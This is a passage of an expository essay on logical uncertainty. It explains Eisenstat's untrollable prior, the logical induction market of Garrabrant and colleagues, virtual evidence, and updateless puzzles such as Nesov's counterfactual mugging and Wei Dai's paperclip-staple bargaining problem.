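The argument about predictable trolls doesn't apply to Eisenstat's prior, because an agent using it never becomes confident about what it will see next. A sequence of announcements becomes less probable as it grows, whether x is true or false, and only the ratio of those two probabilities affects the agent's credence in x. However, the agent can't learn how its source behaves. After a thousand proofs of the form "A implies B", it still expects the next sentence to be a random draw from μ. In the discussion of *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, Demski's hand-drawn version of the result,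 one participant called this "a bit cheaty".

The limits on the agent's credences also protect very few sentences. Since the probabilities add up to 1, at most 100 sentences can have a μ of 1% or more. If each extra bit of length halves the probability, a sentence of 40 bits has a lower limit of around one in a trillion, so a troll can move the agent's credence in it almost anywhere between 0 and 1. Another participant objected that it is unnatural to protect some finite set of sentences when mathematics is full of infinite families whose members are essentially alike. Because the agent's credences converge, the swings must eventually die down for each sentence, a guarantee that no agent covered by Demski's theorem has. But this may take so long that the credences are of little use in the meantime.

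The agent also notices only the simplest contradictions by itself and has to wait for proofs of the rest. One participant found this acceptable because the aim was a prior that trolls couldn't manipulate, rather than a good one. Demski seems to have taken a similar view, since in the illustrated version he still calls logical induction, whose credences also converge, the "gold standard" for logical uncertainty.

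### When the agent finds its own proofs

Demski's main worry was that the agent's own theorem-prover might find proofs in a bad order, with no malicious stranger involved. In his follow-up, he describes the troll as a personification of that bad order.

A mathematician who suspects that A is false might try to refute it by working out its consequences. She finds that A implies B1, then that it implies B2, and so on, but she never reaches a contradiction. If she is unsure of each consequence and conditions on each implication, her credence in A falls steadily. Yet a long search that finds no contradiction should, if anything, make her more confident of A. Her credence falls because she looked for consequences of A and not for consequences of not-A, even though nobody tried to deceive her.

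The mathematician knows how she has been searching, so she could try to apply the Monty Hall correction. She would need the probability of finding these implications if A is true and if A is false. The contestant can easily work out what the host would do for each position of the prize. But what a search procedure finds is a logical fact, and it doesn't depend on a separate fact that could have gone either way. So the mathematician needs credences about her own search, and these are no easier to determine than her credence in A. To get them exactly right for a search that eventually lists every theorem, she would have to be logically omniscient.

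She can still make rough corrections. She could spend as much time on the consequences of not-A as on those of A, so that the two biases partly cancel out. When she finds that A implies B, she could try to prove or refute B before changing her mind about A, because a proof of B would undo the effect of the implication and a refutation of B would also refute A. She could also check how often a similar list of consequences for her earlier conjectures came before a refutation, which would treat her search like any other source with a track record. This last method seems sensible, but it isn't conditioning on theorems, and it relies on her earlier conjectures being similar enough to this one.

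Eisenstat's prior would keep the agent's credence in A from swinging forever, whatever order she searched in. But it would do this by assuming that proofs arrive at random, which is clearly false for someone working through the consequences of A. A wrong assumption about the source can matter as much as ignoring the source. If the Monty Hall contestant wrongly believes the host opened one of the other two doors at random and happened to find it empty, she can condition correctly on his having opened it and still give each remaining door a probability of 1/2.

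## How does logical induction learn about mathematics without Bayes' rule?

A mathematician who asks how often similar searches ended in a refutation is using a track record, which requires no likelihoods. Logical induction builds a complete method out of track records. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's credences as prices in a betting market. It requires only that nobody with limited computing power can make unlimited money from the prices at limited risk, and it proves that many other good properties follow. It doesn't specify how a credence should respond to a new theorem.

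### The market

Each day, a theorem-proving program called a deductive process adds finitely many sentences to a list. By day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

Each sentence A has a share worth $1 if A is true and nothing if A is false. On day n the reasoner sets the share's price, P_n(A), and must buy or sell at that price. A price of 70 cents represents a credence of 0.7.

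Each trader is a program that, on day n, produces a rule for buying and selling based on the prices so far. It must be "efficiently computable", which here means that it produces the rule within a number of steps that is polynomial in n, such as n² or 10n³. A trader can therefore run for longer each day, but if the number of steps in the calculations it is betting on grows exponentially, it eventually can't finish them in time.

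Some shares never pay out because the axioms neither prove nor refute the sentences they concern. Logical induction therefore values a trader's holdings in every "world" that is still plausible. A world assigns true or false to every sentence, and it is plausible on day n if a truth table reveals no conflict with the sentences listed so far. Many plausible worlds are mathematically impossible, like some of the states in Garber's small language, but the truth table doesn't yet reveal this.

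Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but settle neither A nor B. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once the deductive process lists "A or B", at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the trader's shares are worth at least $10, even though nobody will ever prove either sentence.

A trader exploits the market if its net worth, across all days and all worlds plausible on those days, is bounded below but not above. A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

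This demand is much weaker than the classical ban on Dutch books. The bookie who had looked up the 10,000th decimal of pi could still take $50 from a logical inductor, because one loss does not count as exploitation. But if he had an efficient method of finding digits, he couldn't keep winning $50 bets on digit after digit forever.

### Why prices rise before the proofs arrive

Suppose a program takes a whole number n and, after a very long calculation, always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. Let A_n be the sentence "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2". Each A_n is a theorem, because running the program on n proves it. A_n is easy to write down, but suppose the deductive process doesn't list it until day 2^n.

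Now suppose the price of A_n on day n is always 50 cents. A trader buys a share of A_1 on day 1. On day 2 the deductive process lists A_1, so the share is worth $1, and the trader buys a share of A_2. That share pays off on day 4, and the trader buys A_4, which pays off on day 16. It then buys A_16, which pays off on day 65,536. By then the trader has gained $2 and has never been down by more than 50 cents. It can repeat this forever, so it exploits the market.

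The trader has to wait between purchases. If it bought a share of A_n on every day n, it would own 1,000 shares on day 1,000, but the deductive process would have listed only nine of the sentences. In a plausible world where the other 991 are false, the trader would be down $491, and this worst-case loss would keep growing.

The same strategy works against any fixed price below $1, with smaller gains. So in a logical inductor, the price of A_n on day n can fall below 99 cents only finitely many times, and the same is true for 99.9 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that P_n(A_n) approaches 1 as n grows for every efficiently computable sequence of theorems. For example, the price of A_30 may be close to $1 by day 30, although the deductive process won't list A_30 until day 1,073,741,824. The result isn't limited to one sentence a day. Applying the theorem separately to the odd-numbered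 and even-numbered sentences shows that prices also approach $1 at two sentences a day, and the same method works for ten.

The paper compares this to the situation of the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who received a stream of formulas without proofs from Srinivasa Ramanujan. After verifying enough of them, Hardy could reasonably trust the next ones, however long their proofs might be.

But the theorem covers only sequences in which every sentence is provable, so it doesn't rule out high prices for a pattern that holds for many cases and then fails. Prices for successive cases of Pólya's conjecture could well have risen towards $1 and stayed there until the first counterexample.

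### Finding prices that nobody can exploit

It is not obvious that such prices exist, since there are infinitely many traders and each reacts to the prices. Garrabrant and colleagues construct them in three steps.

"Logical Induction" first lists the traders. No program can pick out exactly the programs that run in polynomial time, so the paper lists every pair of a program and a polynomial and cuts off any program that takes more steps than its polynomial allows. The kth trader on the list joins the market on day k.

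Next, they limit how much each trader can lose. Every trader comes in versions with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. Each version copies the trader's orders but shrinks any order that could bring its net loss above its budget in some plausible world. They then merge all the versions of all the traders into one trader, weighting the version of trader k with budget b by 2^(−k−b).

Finally, the algorithm sets each day's prices so that the combined trader gains almost nothing. Suppose there is a single sentence, priced at p dollars, and the combined trader has only two members. The first orders 0.6 − p shares, so it buys below 60 cents and sells above. The second orders 3 × (0.8 − p). Their orders add up to 3 − 4p, which is zero at a price of 75 cents. At that price the first sells 0.15 shares and the second buys 0.15, so their combined holdings don't change.

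With many sentences, an order for shares in one can depend on the prices of all the others, so no simple formula gives the right prices. The proof uses a rule that adds to each price the number of shares the combined trader orders, then replaces any result below 0 with 0 and any result above 1 with 1. This rule is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices the combined trader orders nothing, except perhaps shares that it buys for $1 or sells for $0, and it can't profit from either. A computer can find prices close enough to these by trying one list of fractions after another until the combined trader can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n in any world. Its gains over all days then add up to less than $1.

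The fixed-point theorem applies only if a trader's orders change gradually with the price. A trader that buys whenever the price is below 50 cents and sells otherwise has no price at which it would stop trading, so the framework doesn't allow such traders.

The budgets limit the versions' total loss, weighted by their shares in the combined trader, to at most $2. If one version gained without limit, the others' losses couldn't cancel its gains, so the combined trader would gain without limit too. But the combined trader gains less than $1, so no trader on the list exploits the market.

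The same reasoning bounds how much a trader can make. Adding the combined trader's $1 to the others' $2 gives a maximum of $3, and dividing that by the trader's weight gives a bound of 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. With a $1 budget, the bound is $6,144 for the tenth trader and has more than 300 digits for the thousandth, but the criterion only requires it to be finite.

### What else follows

Most of the other results have the same form. If the prices lacked some good property, a trader could profit from the defect forever.

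Suppose the price of a sentence kept dropping below 40 cents and climbing back above 60. A trader could buy at the low price and sell at the high one, gaining at least 20 cents each time and risking at most 40. So the price of every sentence A must converge to a limit, P_∞(A). This holds whatever order the theorems arrive in, so nobody can keep a logical inductor's credence swinging forever by choosing which proofs it sees, as Demski's troll could with other agents.

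Similar trades show that the limits are coherent. Theorems get a limiting credence of 1 and refutable sentences get 0, and if the axioms prove that A implies B, then P_∞(A) is no higher than P_∞(B). Garrabrant and colleagues point out that Demski's 2012 approximation is also coherent in the limit. Logical induction also makes prices behave well while they are still converging. If the program above outputs exactly one of 0, 1 and 2 for each n, the prices of the three possible outputs on day n must eventually add up to about $1, long before anybody has run the program for that n. If exactly three sentences out of every seven in some series are true, the seven prices must eventually add up to about $3.

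The traders may find no pattern in the digits of pi. Let B_n say that the digit of pi at a certain position is a 7, and let the positions grow so fast with n that nobody can compute the digits in time. If the price of B_n stayed at 15 cents and a tenth of these sentences were true, a trader who sold a share of each would make 5 cents per share on average. The theorem requires that a tenth of the sentences be true in any infinite subsequence the traders can efficiently single out, even with the help of the market's prices. Nobody has proved that the digits of pi meet this condition, but if they do, P_n(B_n) approaches 0.1, the 10% credence that earlier proposals could not derive. The price of each particular B_n later goes to 0 or 1, when the deductive process gets to that digit.

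A reasoner is well calibrated if about 80% of the sentences it gives a credence of 0.8 are true, and so on for other credences. For a logical inductor, if the share of true sentences among those priced at about 80 cents approaches a limit, that limit is about 80%. But the share may not approach a limit. Suppose the sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and every sentence in a block says that the same unpredictable digit is even, with a different digit for each block. A credence of 0.5 is right for each sentence. But if the sentences in the seventh block are true, then at the end of that block at least 90% of the sentences so far are true, and the reasoner looks badly calibrated. The paper gives a stronger guarantee for sequences in which a trader can find out whether each sentence is true before the next one comes up.

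Suppose the price of a sentence that the axioms don't settle fell towards 0. A trader with $1 could buy one share when the price dropped below 50 cents, another when it dropped below 25 cents, and so on. It would collect more and more shares without ever spending more than its dollar, and in some plausible world each share would be worth $1. So the price of an unsettled sentence can't go to 0, and by a similar argument it can't go to 1.

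As a result, if Goldbach's conjecture is true but the axioms can't prove it, a logical inductor will never become certain of it, even as the deductive process lists confirmed cases without end. Hutter's prior was designed to become certain of generalisations in such cases. Garrabrant and colleagues gave up that property, citing a proof by Will Sawin and Demski that no computable method can approach credences that combine it with open-mindedness about unsettled sentences and even weak coherence.

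Similarly, a logical inductor becomes confident that Peano arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction with up to f(n) symbols, for any computable function f, however fast f grows. But its credence that Peano arithmetic is consistent, meaning that no proof of any length reaches a contradiction, stays strictly between 0 and 1.

The last group of results concerns a logical inductor's credences about itself. One example is its price for the sentence "on day n, the price of this sentence is below 80 cents". If the price were clearly below 80 cents, the sentence would be true and traders would buy it, whereas if the price were clearly higher, the sentence would be false and they would sell. The price therefore approaches 80 cents, so closely that no efficient trader can exploit a guess about which side it will fall on.

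A logical inductor also comes to trust its later credences. Its current credence in a sentence approaches its current expectation of what that credence will be on some later day, so if it expects to be more confident tomorrow, it should be more confident already. Bayesians meet the same condition when they expect new observations, but here it also covers changes that come from further calculation. Roughly, the inductor's credence in A, given that it will later be more than 95% confident of A, is at least about 0.95. This trust applies to the algorithm as mathematically defined, not to the number a computer prints tomorrow, which could be wrong if a cosmic ray hit the memory.

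### Where is the evidence?

A new theorem rules out some of the plausible worlds, which changes what the traders' holdings are worth. Traders that bet on the theorem can then place larger orders, and those that bet against it may have to place smaller ones. The fixed-point search then finds new prices. No step calculates how probable the theorem would be if some other sentence were true, or if it were false. A proof of one sentence changes the price of another only by affecting traders' orders or budgets.

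In a very simple market this amounts to Bayes' rule. Suppose two traders with $1 each bet on a series of similar sentences. The optimist gives each sentence a credence of 0.9 and the sceptic 0.3, and each trader splits all its money between shares for and against the sentence in those proportions. The price is 60 cents. The optimist spends 90 cents on shares that pay $1 if the sentence is true and gets 1.5 of them, while the sceptic spends 30 cents and gets 0.5. If the deductive process then lists the sentence, the optimist has $1.50 and the sceptic has $0.50. The price of the next sentence is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3, or 75 cents.

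A Bayesian who started with equal credence in the two methods would also give the optimist's method 3/4 after this result, because 0.9 is three times 0.3. A trader's share of the wealth plays the same role as the Bayesian's credence in a method, growing or shrinking in proportion to the probability the trader gave to what happened.

The traders in a logical inductor don't have to be hypotheses like these. One might only compare the prices of A and "not-not-A", buying the cheaper one and selling the more expensive one. Another might check whether sentences priced at 90 cents turn out true 90% of the time, and sell them if too few do. Neither trader predicts which theorems will appear next, so Bayes' rule has no likelihood to use, yet both improve the prices. Garrabrant and colleagues concede in their shorter paper that this way of updating is "not very transparent", but leave open the possibility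 of a more principled account of how a single inference should change a single credence.

One can treat the deductive process as another trader, with unlimited money, that buys every share of a theorem at $1. It can't do any damage because it never reverses its position. On this view, a proof and a hunch differ in how much money backs them and how far that money moves the price. A trader with limited funds that buys simple sentences whenever they get very cheap would supply a weaker kind of evidence. This helps us picture partial evidence in mathematics, but it doesn't explain why the deductive process should have unlimited money, which we give it because we already trust proofs.

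### Virtual evidence and the Bayesian's reply

Some philosophers had already dropped the assumption that evidence is always a proposition one becomes certain of. Richard Jeffrey gave the example of a person who looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight and becomes more confident that it is green. She can't name anything she has learned for certain that would justify exactly this change. Jeffrey called his position "radical probabilism".

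Jeffrey's rule for such cases uses the new credence in the proposition directly affected to update the credences in other propositions. Suppose a mathematician has a credence of 0.5 in a lemma. She gives a conjecture a credence of 0.9 if the lemma is true and 0.3 if it is false, so her overall credence in the conjecture is 0.6. She skims a proof of the lemma, finds it fairly convincing and raises her credence in the lemma to 0.8. Her credence in the conjecture should then be 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78.

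Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, describes the same change by the strength of the evidence. Skimming the proof moved the odds on the lemma from 1:1 to 4:1, so it supplied "virtual evidence" with a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1. Unlike ordinary conditioning, this approach doesn't need a proposition that states what she learned.

When successive changes are described by the new credences they set, their order can affect the result. Suppose A and B each have a credence of 0.5, with an 80% probability that they have the same truth value. Setting B to 0.6 raises A to 0.56, and then setting A to 0.6 raises B to about 0.62. In the reverse order, A ends at about 0.62 and B at 0.6. Changes described by likelihood ratios give the same result in either order, because the ratios multiply.

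A classical Bayesian has a good reply, which is to condition on the event that supplied the uncertain evidence. Suppose a neighbour phones to say that she thinks she heard the burglar alarm. Pearl would treat the call as virtual evidence about the alarm, but the homeowner can get the same answer by conditioning on the call itself, if he knows how likely she is to phone with and without an alarm. If she says she is 99% sure, he doesn't have to accept 99 to 1, since he may know that she exaggerates. The mathematician could likewise condition on "I skimmed the proof for ten minutes and found it fairly convincing".

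This seems right about phone calls, and it may be right about skimming a proof, if she has skimmed enough proofs to know how often the convincing ones were correct. It works less well for a logical inductor, whose new prices come from a search for a fixed point at which all the traders' orders balance. There may be several such points. To describe the change as conditioning, we would need an event with known likelihoods, and the only obvious candidate is "the search ended at these prices". But those prices are already the new credences, so conditioning on that event would only record what the search had already found.

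Pearl's version has the same weakness. With suitable likelihood ratios, virtual evidence can represent almost any change of credence, as long as no credence rises from 0. So a logical inductor does update on virtual evidence, but we have to look at the traders to see which changes are reasonable.

The Bayesian can also argue that conditioning is the best policy for somebody with a given prior. This is a strong argument when all new information comes from observation. But a reasoner who isn't logically omniscient can improve the prior itself by thinking about it, and the argument doesn't cover that.

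A related problem arises when a prior leaves out the truth. Suppose a Bayesian is certain that a coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time, and it is in fact fair. Every toss multiplies her odds by 3/2 or 2/3, and her credence swings back and forth forever. With a coin, this needs an exact tie between the hypotheses, because if it leaned even slightly towards heads, the 60% hypothesis would win in the end. The swings are harder to dismiss in mathematics, because for agents that condition on theorems, the order of the proofs can cause them without a tie.

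### Conditioning and letting it run

A logical inductor does have conditional credences. Its credence in A given B on day n is P_n(A and B) / P_n(B), as usual, but capped at 1. The cap is necessary because early prices may be inconsistent. For example, if "A and B" costs 12 cents on day 17 and B costs 1 cent, the ratio is 12.

Despite such cases, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that conditioning a logical inductor on a sentence gives a logical inductor for the original axioms plus that sentence. For example, conditioning a logical inductor for bare logic on the axioms of Peano arithmetic gives a logical inductor for arithmetic.

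Conditioning on a sentence uses only the market's current prices and takes the sentence as true. Letting the market run gives the traders more time, and the deductive process may or may not list the sentence. Suppose that on day 100 the prices of A and B are 50 cents each and "A and B" costs 25 cents. Conditioning on "A implies B" lowers the credence in A to 1/3, as it did for the agents that Demski's troll manipulates. If the deductive process lists "A implies B" instead, the price of A might also fall to 33 cents. But some traders may have tracked thousands of similar implications and found that the sentence in A's position was true about half the time. They would start buying A well before the price fell that low.

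Conditioning a logical inductor on a theorem makes no difference in the long run. If the axioms prove B, the price of B approaches $1, so the conditional and unconditional credences in A approach the same limit. Conditioning on a sentence that the axioms don't settle can change the limit, because it amounts to adopting a new axiom. An agent with a fixed prior learns only by conditioning on theorems, and each misleading update carries over into the next. A logical inductor can safely condition on a growing list of theorems, provided the list is efficiently computable, because it computes each day's conditional credences from prices that the traders have corrected in the meantime.

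So a logical inductor can take a theorem into account in two ways, and only the first looks like Bayesian evidence. Conditioning on B uses the current prices to work out what else to believe if B is true. Further computation changes the prices themselves, including the conditional ones.

### How much the guarantees are worth

All of these guarantees concern the long run. According to a theorem in the paper, a logical inductor remains one if somebody sets every price on the 23rd day to 0. The same goes for any finite number of days, so the criterion permits nonsensical prices for the first million years. This matters for proposals in which an agent uses an inductor's early credences to choose its policy.

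A program also cannot work out in general how long to wait. If it could compute, for any sentence, a day after which the price stays within 10 cents of its limit, then checking the price on that day would distinguish theorems from refutable sentences. Theorems would cost at least 90 cents by then, and refutable sentences at most 10. No program can distinguish the two for Peano arithmetic, a fact the argument about trolls also relied on.

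The algorithm is also very slow, even though the traders it has to withstand are efficient. Each day it simulates more traders, gives them more time, and searches by brute force through possible lists of prices. Garrabrant and colleagues call their method "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They note that a stricter limit on the traders, such as n² steps, could give a faster but "dumber" inductor.

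The order of the list of traders matters too. A pattern-finder at place 10 can affect the prices almost at once, while one at place 1,000 has so little weight that it may have to win an astronomical sum before it noticeably affects them. If two logical inductors have the same axioms but different lists, their prices will eventually converge on every sentence that the axioms prove or disprove. Their prices for other sentences may differ forever, and the criterion doesn't determine which are right. Logical induction therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of list, much as a Bayesian depends on an arbitrary choice of prior.

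It is also unclear whether logical induction solves the problem of old evidence. A trader that joins late with a good theory can profit only from prices that are still wrong, and earns nothing for explaining results that prices already reflect. Garrabrant and colleagues list using old evidence among the things a good reasoner should do, but describe their method's performance on it as "interesting but unclear".

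The method also doesn't address Savage's complaint about the effort of computing digits of pi. A logical inductor has no way to select which questions to work on, so it can't focus its computation on a digit that somebody has bet on, or skip that digit because it isn't worth computing.

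## Should a decision take account of mathematical possibilities already ruled out?

An agent with a sensible credence in a mathematical claim must still decide how to act on it. Usually it can just bet at the matching odds. In 2011 Vladimir Nesov proposed a thought experiment, "Counterfactual Calculation", in which the right choice is less obvious.

A student taking a test must say whether Q is even, where Q is a whole number given by a formula too complicated for her to work out. She has no reason to favour either answer. She types the formula into an old calculator, which is right 99% of the time and makes its errors at random. It displays "even", so she writes that down. Omega then asks her about the world in which the calculator displayed "odd" after she typed in the same formula on the same occasion. She chooses the final answer that Omega will write on the test paper in that world,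 overriding whatever her counterpart there writes.

### Even or odd?

Q is the same number in both worlds, since only the display differs. The student is 99% sure that Q is even, and if it is, her counterpart's calculator made a mistake. So she should choose "even".

But suppose she had picked a rule for answering Omega before she used the calculator. Imagine 200 tests like hers, 100 in which Q is even and 100 in which it is odd. The calculator displays "odd" in one of the tests where Q is even and in 99 of the tests where Q is odd. If her rule is to choose "odd" for the tests with an "odd" display, she gets 99 of those 100 right, and if her rule is to choose "even" for them, she gets one right. An updateless agent compares rules in this way, so it chooses "odd".

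Neither calculation contains a mistake. The first counts students who saw "even", and Q is even for 99 out of 100 of them. The second counts papers from tests where the display was "odd", on the assumption that a student who saw "even" chooses the answer on every such paper. When Q is odd, only one student in 100 sees "even", but her choice is written on 99 papers.

The student could also mix the two approaches by accepting that Q is probably even but weighting the possible worlds according to the calculator's reliability. There is a 99% chance that Q is even, in which case the calculator displays "odd" in 1% of the worlds, and a 1% chance that Q is odd, in which case it displays "odd" in 99% of them. Since 0.99 × 0.01 equals 0.01 × 0.99, the two answers tie. One of Nesov's readers described almost this trade-off and chose "odd", because he preferred being wrong in a few worlds to a small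 chance of being wrong in nearly all of them.

As in the Monty Hall problem, the answer also depends on how Omega picked the other world. If Omega always describes a world with the opposite display, its question gives the student no information about Q, and her credence should stay at 99%. If it picked at random among all the worlds where she typed in Q, and happened to pick one that showed "odd", she has two equally reliable readings that disagree, and her credence should fall to 50%. Another reader pointed out that it matters what Omega changed. If it only tampered with the display, she should say "even", but if it repaired a fault in the calculator and the display then changed to "odd", she should say "odd".

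Much of this doesn't depend on mathematics. One reader replaced Q with a coin in a sealed box. Somebody shakes the box and puts it down, a scanner that is usually right reports heads, and Omega asks about the world where the scanner reported tails. If the coin had already landed when the two worlds diverged, it shows the same side in both, so "heads" looks right. But "tails" looks right if we consider all the ways the shaking could have gone, because most reports of tails are correct.

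The difference is that the coin could logically have landed on either side, whereas 100 of the 200 tests are logically impossible if they all involve the same formula.

Nesov also suggested a more extreme version. Suppose the student has established that Q is even by a method that fails once in a trillion uses, and her counterpart has only a calculator that is wrong one time in ten and displays "odd". Updateless reasoning still favours "odd", because nine in ten of that calculator's "odd" displays are right. Nesov concluded that even a proof seems to give knowledge only about the situation in which somebody found it. One could equally conclude that updateless reasoning shouldn't apply to proofs.

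### Counterfactual mugging

Nesov had introduced a better-known puzzle of this kind in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega tells an agent that it has tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would pay the $100 after tails. The agent knew nothing about the game before the toss and will never meet Omega again. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran seems to have reported a similar case in 2007, which he credited to a researcher named Korff.

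Once the coin has landed tails, paying just costs the agent $100. But before the toss, the policy of paying has an expected value of

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. Someone who knew about the game in advance could sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 if she refused, which would give her a reason to pay. People who discuss the puzzle generally agree that she should do this if she can. They disagree about what she should do if she never had the chance.

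An updateless agent pays. A causal agent refuses because paying has no good effects, and an evidential agent refuses because it already knows that the coin landed tails.

In a postscript, Nesov asks us to assume that the coin is deterministic, so that in almost every branch of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics it lands tails and nobody gets the $10,000. Otherwise the agent could pay to benefit versions of itself in branches where the coin landed heads.

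One early objection involved "No-mega", a being that gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If an agent expects to meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, refusing is worth $10,000 × p and paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − p), so paying is the better policy only if p is below about 33%. The usual reply is that the agent has met Omega and has no reason to believe in No-mega. An updateless agent can't quite use this reply, because it doesn't update on meeting Omega, but it can answer that a being who rewards payers is just as likely as one who rewards refusers. Still, the objection shows that the $4,950 depends on a prior over predictors.

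### Replacing the coin with a digit of pi

Later in 2009 Nesov replaced the coin with the 10,000th decimal of pi. Omega announces that the digit is 8 and asks for $100 because it is even. Had it been odd, Omega would have given $10,000 to an agent that would pay if the digit were even. For an agent that started with a credence of 0.5 that the digit was even, a policy of paying has the same expected value as before, $4,950. Nesov wanted to attack the intuition that a coin could have landed the other way but a logical truth couldn't have been different.

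The prediction is harder to make sense of than it was with the coin. Suppose Omega uses the next decimal instead, which is 5. The digit is odd, so to decide whether the agent gets $10,000, Omega has to work out what the agent would do if the digit were even. It can't do this by running a copy of the agent, because an agent that can calculate the digit will get a 5.

Nesov's solution is for Omega to alter the agent's code. Suppose the program includes the line "if the 10,001st decimal of pi is odd, pay $100". The condition is true, so the unaltered program would pay. Omega replaces the condition with the fixed value "false" before running the program, so the program doesn't pay and the agent gets nothing. This creates no contradiction, because Omega has only substituted a fixed value for the result of a calculation, without changing the arithmetic. Nesov thinks we do the same when we ask what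 somebody would have done if a coin had landed heads, since we take their state of mind and change what it records about the coin.

The record of a coin flip comes from one observation, and we know where it enters the program. But the calculation of a digit could be scattered through the code or written so obscurely that nobody could find it. Nesov argues that the question determines what to replace, because anyone who asks what the agent would do if the digit were even is already referring to some part of its reasoning.

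That is plausible for a remote digit of pi, which hardly affects anything else the agent believes. Wei Dai asked what Omega should do if the bet concerned whether 0 is odd, and what 13 × 3 would be if 3 × 3 were 8. In ordinary long multiplication, the answer would be 30 + 8 = 38. But a machine that multiplies in binary never uses 3 × 3 as a step, so it would still get 39. Nesov replied by asking which 3 × 3 he meant, since the question has no answer until someone specifies a step in a particular procedure. Nesov seems right, but he also concedes much of the objection, because the arithmetic alone doesn't determine what would follow if it were different.

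In Nesov's second interpretation, the position of the digit is random. Omega could have asked about the 10,001st decimal instead of the 10,000th, and the agent would have found that digit to be odd. Every outcome in this version is possible, so it is no longer a case about impossible arithmetic.

### What does Omega calculate?

Wei Dai's main objection was that there is no objective answer to what an agent would do if the digit were different, and that the result depends on how somebody programmed Omega. But there is an objective answer to what the agent would do if it were told that the digit is different, because one can run its program with that message as input. He added that an agent that knew Omega's code would rewrite itself in whatever way got it the reward. He concluded that no decision algorithm can handle every such Omega without wanting to modify itself.

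In a related discussion, he argued that an agent should act on its own calculation. Suppose it can't work out the digit now but will be able to when Omega arrives. It could adopt the rule that it refuses if it finds the digit is even and pays if it finds the digit is odd. If the digit is even, the agent keeps its $100. If the digit is odd, the copy that Omega simulates also finds it odd and pays, so the agent gets $10,000.

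Nesov replied that Omega works out what the agent would do if the digit were even, rather than predicting what the agent will actually do. Under this rule, the agent would refuse. The two were describing different predictors, and the best rule depends on which one the agent faces. The table gives the expected payoffs for an agent that starts at 50-50.

| Agent's rule | Omega runs the program unaltered | Omega replaces the result of the calculation |
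|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |
| Pay only if it finds the digit odd | $5,000 | $0 |

Wei Dai later found a reason to pay the second kind of Omega without supposing that the digit could have been different. If Omega runs altered copies, an agent whose calculation comes out even can't tell whether the digit is even or the agent is a copy whose result Omega has replaced. Because of this ordinary uncertainty about its own situation, the agent should remain unsure of the digit, and paying looks good. But the argument only works if Omega runs the altered program. If Omega makes its prediction by studying the code, there is no copy that the agent might be.

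In Scott Garrabrant's card game, no predictor has to suppose anything impossible. Alice gets a high or a low card and may show it to Bob, who knows her policy. Bob then states his honest probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If her card is low, she can avoid any loss by showing it. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that any card she hides is high, and she will lose $1 whenever she gets a high card, for an average loss of 50 cents. If she never shows a card, Bob always says 1/2 and she always loses 25 cents.

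So Alice should hide a low card, even though this costs her 25 cents in the hand she is playing and benefits her only if the card is high. Abram Demski points out that we can make the card depend on logic by using a random number generator whose outputs neither player can predict. Bob only needs to know how Alice responds to each card, not what would happen if arithmetic were different. Chris Leong notes that Alice has a reason to hide a low card in a single game only if Bob is good at predicting her.

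### Can the agent trust Omega's choice of digit?

An Omega that already knows the digits of pi could choose an even one to collect $100. In Nesov's puzzle, Omega's decision to play doesn't depend on the digit, but an agent would need some reason to believe that. A participant in the discussion of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012), a LessWrong post by the user cousin_it, argued that this matters more for a digit than for a coin, because Omega can inspect the digit before making the offer, while a fair toss breaks any connection between Omega's motives and the result.

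His remedy was for Omega to toss a coin to decide whether an odd or an even digit wins. If he could check that Omega had chosen honestly, he would pay even if the digit had become as obvious to him as 2 + 2 = 4. This is a sensible precaution against being exploited, but it makes the random element a physical coin again.

Even when Omega is honest, the agent needs to assign a probability to a possibility it has ruled out. Another version of the puzzle uses the first digit of 2^65,536, which is 2. Omega asks for $10 because the digit is even, and would have paid $9 if it were odd. If even and odd digits are equally likely, the policy of paying loses 50 cents on average. But the first digits of such numbers tend to follow Benford's law, which makes small digits more common and gives an even digit a probability of only about 39%. With that probability, the policy gains about $1.57 on average.

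The agent knows that the digit is even, so it has to reconstruct how likely it would have considered this if it hadn't known. Glymour complained that no such credence is available for Mercury's orbit. The agent faces a similar difficulty, but it needs the credence to make a decision.

### Paperclips and staples

In Wei Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012), an agent wants only to maximise the number of paperclips. Omega tells it that the millionth digit of pi is odd, and the agent's own calculation gives the same answer. Because the digit is odd, Omega has given the agent control of a universe that can produce either 10^10 paperclips or 10^20 staples. If the digit had been even, Omega would have made a universe that could produce either 10^20 paperclips or 10^10 staples, and given control of it to an agent that wants only staples.

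The staple maximiser now asks for control of the universe. It says that before either knew the digit, each would have agreed to give the universe to the other. That agreement would have given the paperclip maximiser a 1/2 chance of 10^20 paperclips instead of a 1/2 chance of 10^10.

Wei Dai found both answers troubling. If the paperclip maximiser should agree, it seems that agents must honour every deal they would have made if they hadn't known some logical fact. He asked whether this applies even to the fact that 1 + 1 = 2. If the maximiser should refuse, it is unclear whether it should also have refused before anyone knew the digit, when the exchange looked excellent to both sides.

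He gives a more realistic example of two people who are building an AI together and must agree on its goals. They don't know how powerful it will be or how efficiently it could serve each of them, and some of what they don't know is logical facts. They could settle now on how much weight each person's goals should get, or let the AI work out a bargain once it knows more. A third option is to negotiate as if they knew less than they do.

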